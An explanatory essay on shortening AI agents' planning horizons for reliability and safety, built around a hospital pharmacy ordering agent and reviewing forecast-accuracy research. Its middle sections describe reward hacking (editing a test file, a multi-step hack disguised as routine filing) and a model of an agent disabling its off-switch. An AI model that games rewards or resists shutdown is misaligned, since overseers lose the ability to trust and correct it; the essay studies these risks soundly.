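# Short planning horizons as a safety measure for AI systems that predict poorly

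## What it means to shorten a system's horizon

A planning horizon is how far into the future a decision-maker counts the consequences of a choice. A chess program that searches six moves deep has a horizon of six moves, and a shop that budgets quarter by quarter has one of about three months. If an AI system predicts the distant future badly, its designers can shorten its horizon so that it plans and acts only a little way ahead before reassessing. Engineers do this with robots and power grids to make them more reliable, meaning they make fewer honest errors. AI safety researchers are also interested because a system that doesn't count next year's consequences may have no motive to scheme for them. A shorter horizon can provide one of these benefits without the other.

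An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and observes their results without a person directing each step. One such agent might order stock for a hospital pharmacy. Every morning it reads the stock levels and decides how much of each medicine to buy. Suppliers take a few days to deliver, and demand fluctuates. Patients go without medicine if the agent orders too little, and the pharmacy has to throw out expired medicine if it orders too much.

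Researchers have built agents much like this one. Kaur and Prakash (2026), in *Learning to replenish*, trained a program to set order quantities in a pharmaceutical supply chain and tested it on real inventory data. Hospitals can also use much simpler methods. The hospital in *Applying Simulation Optimization to Minimize Drug Inventory Costs* sets a minimum and a maximum for each drug, and when stock drops below the minimum, the pharmacy orders enough to get back to the maximum. This rule uses only the current stock level, and any looking ahead was done by whoever chose the minimum and maximum.

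### The different horizons

The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead the agent predicts. A hospital's agent might estimate demand for an antibiotic on each of the next 365 days. The *skill horizon* is the distance at which its forecasts stop beating a simple baseline, such as the historical average, and it may be much nearer. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) matches short forecasts to operations and scheduling, medium ones to budgets, and long ones to strategy and capacity. It adds that for restocking, the error that matters is the cumulative error over the delivery time. If delivery takes three days, an agent that guesses 20 boxes too high for Monday and 20 too low for Tuesday has done little harm, because the errors cancel.

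The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the agent counts consequences when it chooses an action. An agent that has a year of forecasts may still count only the shortages and waste of the next two weeks. The *evaluation horizon* is how far ahead consequences matter to the hospital. It is longer here because the hospital is responsible for the whole year's spending and for every patient that year. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats the evaluation horizon as a fixed part of the problem and the planning horizon as a setting of the planning program that can differ from it.

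An agent's *action horizon* is the number of planned actions it takes before it looks again and re-plans. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this for robots, where a controller predicts H movements and executes the first K of them. The robot re-plans after every movement if K is 1, and carries out its whole plan on old observations if K equals H. In the stock control method described in *A comparison of non-stationary stochastic lot-sizing strategies* (2016), the planner draws up orders for the entire planning horizon, places only the imminent one, and plans again when the next period begins. Control engineers call this pattern receding-horizon control, or model predictive control.

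The *optimisation horizon* is how far back in time a reward can reinforce an earlier action during training. Suppose the agent orders extra insulin on Monday, and on Friday that insulin prevents a shortage. With an optimisation horizon of a week, preventing the shortage makes the agent more likely to place similar orders in future. With a horizon of one day, the order is reinforced only by rewards received on Monday, so preventing the shortage has no effect on what the agent learns about ordering.

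Finally, *task length* is the time the agent works on its own before a person or an independent check reviews the work. The chief pharmacist might review the orders every Friday, or twice a year. Task length differs from the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR publishes for AI models, though the two are easy to confuse. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human expert, and reports the difficulty at which a model succeeds, for example, half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time, or run unattended for a week on something else.

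Designers can shorten any of these while leaving others long. The pharmacy agent can forecast a year ahead, plan two weeks ahead and re-plan every morning. It can also plan two weeks ahead and run unreviewed for years. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines a similar agent, which looks only N steps ahead but goes on acting indefinitely. The one real constraint is that a long planning horizon needs at least a crude long forecast, because an agent cannot explicitly weigh consequences it does not predict.

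The distances can differ widely within a single experiment. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put AI agents based on language models in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Orders took three days to arrive, and stock expired 30 or 90 days after reaching the warehouse. The agents received new figures every day but were scored on their net assets at the end, so the evaluation horizon was half a year. Four of the five agents fell short of a rule-based baseline. Among other difficulties, agents struggled to turn feedback into better policies, even with daily figures.

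Here, "forecast horizon" means how far ahead a system predicts. In operations research, it means a planning period so long that nothing after its end could change today's best decision, as *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines it.

### Rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from trial and error, has terms for the parts of this problem. The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the stock on the shelf, the orders on the way, and the day of the week. An *action* is a choice, here an order quantity. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as the hospital's simple minimum-and-maximum rule. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. The pharmacy might award a point for every prescription it fills and deduct something for every box that expires.

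Since actions have delayed effects, the agent needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual method multiplies each further step by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

If every reward equals 1, the sum of discounted rewards is 1/(1−γ). A discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 and one of 0.99 gives 100, as if the agent counted 10 or 100 steps in full and ignored the rest. This sum is called the *effective horizon*, and Jiang and colleagues note that some planning programs use it as the number of steps to search. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

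A discount factor γ reduces the weight of future outcomes gradually, with no sharp cut-off. Suppose each step is a day and a box bought today will expire unused in 30 days. At γ = 0.99, the agent counts about 74% of the cost of that waste when it places the order. At γ = 0.9, it counts only about 4%, so it will over-order. The length of a step matters just as much, because 100 steps are more than three months if the agent acts daily and about four days if it acts hourly.

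In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and collects rewards, and a learning procedure adjusts its policy to make actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. The discount factor sets the optimisation horizon when it is used in this procedure, and the planning horizon when it is used in a program that searches through possible futures before each decision. A developer may change one horizon without changing the other. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case for training, in which the procedure reinforces each action only by its own reward, equivalent to γ = 0. They also point out that such training can still produce coherent behaviour over longer stretches, as when language models that learn to predict one word fragment at a time write coherent paragraphs.

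Training of this kind reinforces whatever scores well, which may not be what the designers intended. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a simple example. A model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle, and its answer is checked by a test file that the model can edit. The model can rewrite the test so that every answer passes and get full reward without solving the puzzle.

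In the pharmacy, if the reward falls whenever the database records a shortage, the agent might hack it in a single step by marking a drug as discontinued on the day it runs out. A slower hack would begin with the agent reclassifying an expensive drug as "special order only", which earns no reward at the time. Weeks later, the agent would let the stock run down, and the pharmacy would save on storage without a shortage appearing in the records. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking *multi-step* when at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high return. Such a hack is harder to catch because the first step looks like routine filing to an overseer.

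### Two arguments for a short horizon

According to the reliability argument, if distant predictions are worse than near ones, decisions that rely on near ones should err less, and an agent that reassesses soon can correct the errors it does make. For example, a pharmacy that buys flu medicine weekly, instead of buying its whole winter supply in August, risks only a week's supply on each forecast.

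Engineers already limit how far ahead some systems plan or act. According to *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025), operators of power systems solve a short problem, carry out its first step and then plan again, because long forecasts are unreliable and long problems take too much computing time. In *DiffuseLoco* (2024), the controller for walking robots generates several actions but executes only the first, because errors pile up after a few planned steps. Bardhan, Dawande and colleagues (2013), in *Forecast and rolling horizons under demand substitution and production changeovers*, write that information about later periods generally matters less and less to the current decision, so a planner may lose little by leaving it out.

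In this practice, though, engineers mainly make the action horizon very short, and they still plan several steps ahead. *Optimizing the Marketing of Flexibility for a Virtual Battery* (2023), a study of trading in electricity markets, computes a plan for several days but carries out only one day of it, because a plan for a single day might be unstable and short-sighted. Engineering practice therefore supports frequent replanning more directly than it supports caring only about the near future.

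The safety argument is that a short horizon weakens a system's motives to deceive an overseer, gather resources or resist shutdown, because these actions mostly require a sacrifice now and bring a benefit later. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reasons that a long horizon gives a system time to gain power and use it, and makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well in order to be released. Carlsmith adds that a very capable system might do great harm even in a short time. Holtman also argues that if designers write a reward function that is wrong about events in the far future, an agent that never plans that far ahead will not act on the error.

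Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on the incentive. His imaginary agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and at every step there is a 1% chance that people switch it off for good. It may instead disable the off-switch, which in the model always works. Doing so uses up one step's reward, and after that the agent collects its reward for ever. The two options are worth:

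$$\text{comply: } \frac{1}{1-0.99\,\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{resist: } \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, complying is worth about 50 and resisting 99. At γ = 0.9, complying is worth about 9.2 and resisting 9, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The two options are equal at about γ = 0.91. The short-sighted agent complies only because resisting means giving up one step of reward. Without that loss, resisting would bring an endless run of rewards worth 10, and the agent would resist. In this model, a short horizon makes the later gain too small to outweigh the immediate loss, but the gain disappears entirely only at γ = 0.

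The practical importance of such incentives is less certain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies its main concern as a powerful system that knowingly pursues a long-horizon goal its makers do not share. A system could reach that outcome by carrying the wrong goal over from training, but the paper reports great uncertainty about this route because its authors had not yet seen it produce long-horizon goals.

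The two arguments for short horizons, that they reduce mistakes and that they remove the incentive to scheme, are independent. A pharmacy agent that re-plans every morning to meet a year-long objective may make few mistakes, but it still has every long-term incentive. An agent that cares only about today has no reason to scheme and may still misread demand badly. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay by researchers who favour short-sighted systems, concedes that short-sightedness does not make a system more competent. The argument about scheming also does not depend on poor prediction, because an agent with perfect foresight and no stake in the future would have as little to gain from resisting shutdown as one that could predict only a few days ahead.

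### Six premises

The case for short horizons rests on six premises. The reliability benefit depends on premises 1 to 3, the safety benefit depends on premises 4 and 5, and either benefit is worth having only if premise 6 holds.

1. Prediction worsens with distance. The agent forecasts next week's demand better than next year's, and past some point it does no better than the historical average.
2. Planning less far ahead then gives better decisions. This does not follow from premise 1 alone, because a rough idea of what will expire next month may still be better than none.
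3. Frequent re-planning and review correct errors. For that, the errors have to show up while someone can still undo them.
4. Short optimisation horizons remove the incentive for harmful long plans. The claim has to survive in versions of the method where an overseer's approval stands in for later rewards, since an agent with no guidance about the future would be of little use to a pharmacy.
5. Systems trained this way stay short-sighted. Myopic training describes what the developers reinforce, and myopic cognition describes a system's own lack of concern for later consequences. The training may or may not produce the cognition.
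6. The lost usefulness is bearable. Carlsmith expects demand for agents that are not short-sighted, because people have long-term aims, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, and will want to automate them.

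## How fast forecasts lose accuracy with distance in time

The first premise is that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Weather services, political forecasters and developers of language models have all collected evidence on this. Their results are easier to compare if we know how they score forecasts, because a good score at long range can mean very little.

### Accuracy and skill

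The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the *Brier score*. It is the squared gap between the probability that a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the pharmacy will run short of insulin this month:

$$\text{it runs short: } (0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$$

$$\text{it does not: } (0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$$

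The score for a set of forecasts is the average over all of them. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

A low score doesn't prove insight. Suppose that 2 of 100 medicines leave the market during a year. A person who knows nothing about medicines and predicts that none will leave gets a Brier score of 0.02, which looks excellent. Forecasters therefore measure *skill*, the improvement over a simple baseline:

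$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast at the skill horizon has a skill of 0. Where little changes, a forecast about the distant future can be accurate and still have a skill of 0.

Raw scores can improve with distance in time. The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed more than 47,000 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts. The average Brier score improved from 0.162 for events less than a year away to 0.140 for events more than five years away, probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. Many of these questions took the form "will this happen?", and the answer was usually no. On Metaculus, a stricter forecasting site, scores got slightly worse with distance, from 0.151 to 0.169.

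### Weather

Meteorologists have studied skill horizons more closely than anyone else because they can check their forecasts every day. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states soon develop into different weather. Every forecast starts from a slightly wrong state because nobody can measure every gust of wind.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. If errors double every *d* days, a starting error *e* grows to a size *E* that makes the forecast useless after

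$$T = d \,\log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

If a forecast's error doubles every five days (*d* = 5 days) and starts at one-eighth of the size that makes the forecast useless, the forecast lasts for three doublings, or 15 days. Each halving of the starting error adds five days. By this arithmetic, better instruments could extend the horizon without limit.

The *butterfly effect*, in the strict sense that meteorologists use, limits how far ahead forecasts can reach, even as starting errors shrink. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Each halving of the starting error therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, the total gain would be only ten days. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth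 would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

The horizon also depends on what the forecast is about. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) measures it against climatology, the range of weather at the same time of year in past years. Earlier work at a European weather centre used the same baseline and found a horizon of two to three weeks for daily values of large-scale features of the upper air, and three to four weeks for averages over longer periods and wider areas. Averaging helps because a forecaster may know that a fortnight will be wet without knowing which days it will rain.

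Rauba and colleagues then tested their own machine-learning model, built at the weather company Salient, on almost five years of past weather. Its skill fell quickly for 10 to 15 days and slowly after that. They attribute the fast decline to storms and fronts, which soon become unpredictable, and the slow decline to conditions such as sea temperature and soil moisture, which change over weeks or months. For daily rainfall and wind, skill reached zero after roughly 30 to 40 days. For weekly averages, it lasted 40 to 50 days for rainfall, 50 to 60 for wind, and almost the model's full 126-day range for temperature. Rauba and colleagues call these horizons rough because they depend on how one builds the climatology. Skill may also become too small to be useful well before it reaches zero.

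Forecasts made in real time look less impressive. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a competition in which teams submit machine-learning forecasts of temperature, pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) covers the first two 13-week rounds, in which 39 models produced a full set of forecasts for at least one round. Only five models beat climatology at both three and four weeks in the first round, and seven did in the second. The model that led throughout used machine learning to correct the output of ECMWF's physics-based model. According to ECMWF, the number of models that beat climatology kept growing over the rest of the competition's first year.

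#### Whether machine learning has moved the limit

Vonich and Hakim argue that the two-week limit is not fundamental. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to forecast from the standard record of the atmosphere on a given day. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

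Over 732 starting times in 2020, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecast for day 15 was about as accurate as an ordinary forecast for day 5. Practical skill lasted 27.5 days, and some detectable skill remained until day 33.

This procedure can't produce a forecast, because it requires data on the weather being predicted. It shows that starting states exist from which GraphCast can accurately predict a month of weather, but nobody knows yet whether anyone can find them in time to use them. Some of the improvement came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%.

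GraphCast may also be unable to reveal the atmosphere's limit of predictability. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that machine-learning weather models lack the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grow slowly in these models, whereas in physics-based models they grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they also miss the rapid early growth of very small errors. If GraphCast shares this flaw, a month of skill inside GraphCast is weak evidence of how long the real atmosphere stays predictable.

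The flaw seems to help with ordinary forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the weather. The models learn the average effect of those features on the large ones without picking up their errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that steps forward one hour at a time. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, and errors can build up at each one. But the researchers saw the same pattern in a simplified, simulated atmosphere, where they could add or remove the small features. Models that learned from the complete data behaved more like the real system but made forecasts about seven times worse.

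A system that has to predict far ahead may therefore do better with coarse forecasts than with detailed ones. It may also underestimate their uncertainty, a concern that Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise about probability forecasts several weeks ahead.

### Human forecasters

Politics has no equations like those of the atmosphere, and long-range political forecasts are difficult to score. People often word them too vaguely to judge, or leave out probabilities. Many past forecasting exercises have no baseline, so we can't tell whether the questions were hard. Feedback is also slow, since a person who makes a hundred ten-year forecasts learns nothing from them for a decade. Those forecasts are not independent tests either, because a single event such as a pandemic can upset many of them at once.

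*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few long forecasting records with probabilities and baselines. In 1988, thirteen forecasters estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same questions about a similar list, along with 40 questions on whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The researchers scored the answers in 2022.

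They compared the forecasters with two baselines. One predicts that nothing will change. The other gives every country the same probability of change, equal to the share of countries that changed, which no one could have known in advance. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Subject and distance | Share that changed | "No change" | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
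| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with distance on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. On these rounded figures, the nuclear specialists had no skill against the base rate at five years, when only one of 42 answers was a yes and there was almost nothing to predict. Their skill rose to about 0.67 at ten years and fell to 0.5 at 25. On borders, skill was roughly 0.33 at five and ten years and 0.13 at 25. The skill horizon for borders may therefore be not far beyond 25 years, and the one for nuclear weapons is probably much later.

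Specialists had an advantage only on nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired them within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time against 45% for the generalists. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, however far ahead they forecast.

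These results probably overstate the accuracy of long-range forecasts, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of doing well. The samples were also small, and only three countries changed their nuclear status during the period. Specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while generalists put it at 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the generalists would have scored better if one had broken out by 2007. A good record on ordinary events may therefore be weak evidence of how well a forecaster judges the risk of rare disasters.

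Forecasters also tend to misjudge how risk accumulates. If a country has a 20% chance of changing its borders in five years, and the risk stays constant, its chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25:

$$1-(1-0.2)^2 = 0.36 \qquad\qquad 1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than this formula implies. Nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula. Some of the loss of accuracy at long range may therefore come from arithmetic errors that a computer can avoid.

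Most people's accuracy falls more steeply on shorter-range political forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence agency, compared its ordinary participants with its top performers, whom it called superforecasters. It measured how well each group distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Both groups were nearly perfect just before the close.

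Part of that final improvement comes from the deadline getting closer. Suppose the question is "will this supplier go bankrupt by 31 December?" and the supplier has a 0.1% chance of failing each day. On 1 January, the chance of failure by the deadline is about 31%. If the supplier is still in business on 1 December, the chance is about 3%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score would fall from 0.21 in January to 0.03 in December, even if the forecaster had learned nothing new about the supplier's finances.

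### Language models

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a day, but checking those answers against real events can take months or years. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the wait by using questions about Freeciv, a strategy game in which several simulated civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players play the first 60 turns, and a language model then reads a report on the state of the game. It answers questions about seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270, such as how many cities a civilisation will have. The game then continues, which reveals the correct answers.

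Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at the nearest time point to 0.264 at the farthest, with a peak of 0.287 at the fifth. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the average model did worse than that at the farthest point. For questions about quantities, Lee and colleagues used a related score that compares the predicted range of values with the true value. This error rose at every step and was about 4.8 times as large at the farthest point as at the nearest. The models read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading can't explain the decline.

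The forecasts were also overconfident. In a related analysis of questions about a civilisation's treasury, the model gave a value that the true figure should fall below only 10% of the time. At the two points farthest in the future, the true figure fell below that value about half the time. A system that plans with such forecasts will keep too little in reserve because it underestimates how likely bad outcomes are.

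These numbers come from a game with fixed rules and simple computer opponents, and most of the models that Lee and colleagues name date from 2025. Stronger models may do better. The evidence that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead is still unusually clean, because the model answers every question from the same report and receives no news in between.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test in which models forecast events that people are betting on in a prediction market. The market price gives a baseline, since a contract that costs 80 cents and pays one dollar if an event happens implies a chance of about 80%. Yang and colleagues used 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, and the models made forecasts at several times before each one.

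Both the models and the market became more accurate as an event approached, but the models did better relative to the market far in advance. Several leading models beat the market at that range. In the last hours, the market did better than the models because traders reacted faster to the news. The models could see the market price when they answered, so the comparison isn't fully independent. They also all used the same search program for news, so their weakness near the end may be due more to the search than to their reasoning.

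Overall, the best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, which is well within the margin of error. Anyone who had bet on its forecasts would have lost about 6% of the money. Three-quarters of the events were about sport. Yang and colleagues warn that comparing raw scores at different distances in time confuses a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the event.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions from another prediction market, without news or market prices. On events after the training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the average rate of "yes" answers scored about 0.216, so the models improved on it by only 11% to 15%. Newer versions did no better than older ones. The subject made a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.1 scored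 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, though the exact gap is uncertain because only 34 of the questions were about geopolitics.

Direct comparisons with the best human forecasters date from 2025 or earlier, and the models have changed a great deal since. In their review of earlier work, Li and colleagues report that expert forecasters beat leading models on ForecastBench, a test that uses real events, and that better training and larger models narrowed the gap without closing it. *ForecastBench-Sim* includes a newer human trial, but only ten people took part, and as a group they did about as well as if they had given every possible value equal probability. The trial doesn't show whether people or models can forecast accurately further into the future.

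### One limit for many subjects

The first premise, that forecasts lose accuracy with distance in time, is generally true. Forecast errors grew with distance in the atmosphere, in world politics and in a simulated game. But the rate differs so much between subjects that a single planning limit in days or years works poorly. Daily weather loses most of its predictability within two weeks, while specialists could still identify future nuclear powers 25 years ahead. Even within one subject, a weekly average may be predictable further ahead than daily values.

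Forecasts in a hospital pharmacy also lose accuracy at different rates. The expiry date of a box of antibiotics is on the label, so the agent knows it exactly, however far away it is. The agent may know years in advance when a drug's patent ends and cheaper versions can appear. Demand during an outbreak may be unpredictable more than ten days ahead. An agent that ignores everything beyond two weeks would handle the outbreak sensibly, but it would also ignore an expiry date 30 days away. A better rule would set a separate planning horizon for each quantity, which would require a record of past forecasts.

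Beyond the skill horizon, an agent can still use the baseline. A pharmacist can't predict demand for flu medicine on a particular day next January, but knows that demand is usually higher in January than in July.

All of these tests measure how well someone predicts events they only observe. An agent that plans must also predict the effects of its own actions, which is a separate ability. Suppose that in past records, large antibiotic orders usually came just before weeks of high demand, because pharmacists had heard about outbreaks. A program could predict demand very well from order size, but it would be badly wrong if it concluded that smaller orders would lead to fewer infections. The program has learned P(demand | order), the probability of a given demand when it sees a given order, but to plan, it needs P(demand | do(order)), the probability of that demand if it places the order itself.

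Forecasts of the second kind can rarely be scored against real events, because history runs only once, but a simulation can be rerun with a change. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government or the gold in its treasury, and let the altered game continue. They could then score a model's predictions for the altered game. They tried only two such changes and present them as a demonstration, so the results can't show how quickly the accuracy of these predictions falls as they extend further into the future.

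An agent's predictions about the effects of its own actions could lose accuracy faster than ordinary forecasts, since the agent may try things that no one has tried before. They could also lose accuracy more slowly, because actions can make the future more predictable. A pharmacy that restocks its insulin to 100 boxes every morning can predict roughly how much it will have on the shelf a year from now, even though it doesn't know how much patients will need that day.

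## When planning less far ahead gives better decisions

The second premise is that an agent with unreliable long-range predictions makes better decisions if it plans less far ahead. But with a shorter horizon, the agent also ignores what it does know about later events, such as expiry dates. Shortening the horizon helps only if the prediction errors it avoids would do more damage than ignoring that knowledge.

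Jiang and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their agent doesn't know how its world behaves, so it estimates from past records how often each action leads to each state. It then finds the best policy for the estimated model and follows that policy as if the model were true, a method known as *certainty-equivalence planning*. The *planning loss* is the reward that the agent gives up by doing this:

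$$\text{planning loss} = \max_s \left[\, V^{\text{best}}(s) - V^{\text{agent}}(s) \,\right]$$

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward a policy earns in the real world over the full evaluation horizon, starting from state s.

### How a long horizon magnifies errors

Suppose the pharmacy can switch to a cheaper wholesaler. Switching loses 20 points of reward once, and the lower prices add 1 point a day. The old wholesaler is never late, but one in five of the new one's daily deliveries is, and each late delivery loses 10 points. Late deliveries therefore lose 2 points a day on average, so the switch leaves the pharmacy 1 point a day worse off, in addition to the initial 20.

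The agent has records of only three deliveries from the new wholesaler, and there is a 51% chance that all three arrived on time. If they did, the estimated model contains no late deliveries. An agent with an effective horizon of 10 days expects to save 10 points, less than it would lose by making the switch, so it stays with the old wholesaler. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 days expects to save 100 points and switches. If the hospital's evaluation horizon is also 100 days, it loses about 120 points from the mistake.

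The short horizon protects the pharmacy from being misled by a lucky run in its records. But if the new wholesaler were as punctual as the old one, the short-sighted agent would have given up a saving of 80 points.

Jiang and colleagues describe the first kind of mistake as *overfitting*, which means fitting a rule to chance patterns in its data. They show that as the planning horizon gets longer (as γ rises), more policies can be optimal under some possible model. An agent that knows the rewards and plans with γ = 0 picks the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Barring ties, only one policy does this, so no error in the estimated model can change what the agent does. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

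Raising γ, which makes an agent more far-sighted, never removes a policy from the set of policies that are best in at least one possible world. Suppose a policy is best for a short-sighted agent in some world. If we slow that world down by the right amount, by adding a chance at every step that nothing changes, a more far-sighted agent will rank all policies in the slowed world exactly as the short-sighted agent ranked them in the original, so the same policy is best for both. The more far-sighted agent therefore has at least as many policies to choose from, and an agent with many policies and few records to judge them by will often choose one that only looks good by accident.

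### The bound on planning loss

A theorem in the same paper limits how large the planning loss can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The agent plans with γ, and the evaluation uses γ_eval. R_max is the largest reward in one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The records contain n observations of each action in each state.

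The first term is the loss from ignoring later consequences, and it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model. This loss shrinks as the records grow and increases steeply with γ.

The formula is easier to read in terms of the effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ). If the largest reward is 1, it becomes

$$\text{loss} \le (H_{\text{eval}} - H) + 2cH^2$$

where c stands for the square root. H is squared because it enters twice. The values of two states can differ by as much as H, so one wrong probability can misprice an action by an amount proportional to H, and the agent can repeat that mistake at each of H steps.

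Suppose there are 10 states, 2 actions and 200,000 observations of each action in each state, with γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. If we count all 1,024 policies at every γ, c is about 0.0058.

| γ | Effective horizon | Cost of ignoring the future | Cost of the inaccurate model | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 116.7 | 116.7 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 60 | 18.7 | 78.7 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 66.7 | 13.0 | 79.6 |
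| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 1.2 | 91.2 |

The bound is lowest at H = 1/(4c), or about 43 steps. Quadrupling the data halves c, which doubles this horizon. With more than about 1.1 million observations of each action in each state, shortening the horizon from the full 100 steps no longer lowers the bound.

These bounds are too loose to support much on their own. No policy can earn more than 100 points here, so the loss can't exceed 100, and a bound of 117 adds no information. Even the lowest bound, 79, is compatible with a terrible policy. With 25 observations of each action in each state, the bound is about 100 or more at every γ. The theorem explains why an intermediate horizon might be best, but experiments are needed to show whether it is.

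### The experiments

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state could lead to any of five next states, with randomly generated probabilities, and gave an average reward between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets of each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory recorded 10 random actions and their results, so the largest datasets had about 25 observations per action and state. They then planned with eleven values of γ, from 0 to 0.99, and measured each policy's loss in the true problem.

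The loss was high for agents that planned very few or very many steps ahead and lowest in between. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem. For every dataset size, the best γ was on average between 0.4 and 0.65. The agents did best with an effective horizon of only two or three steps, although the evaluation horizon was 100.

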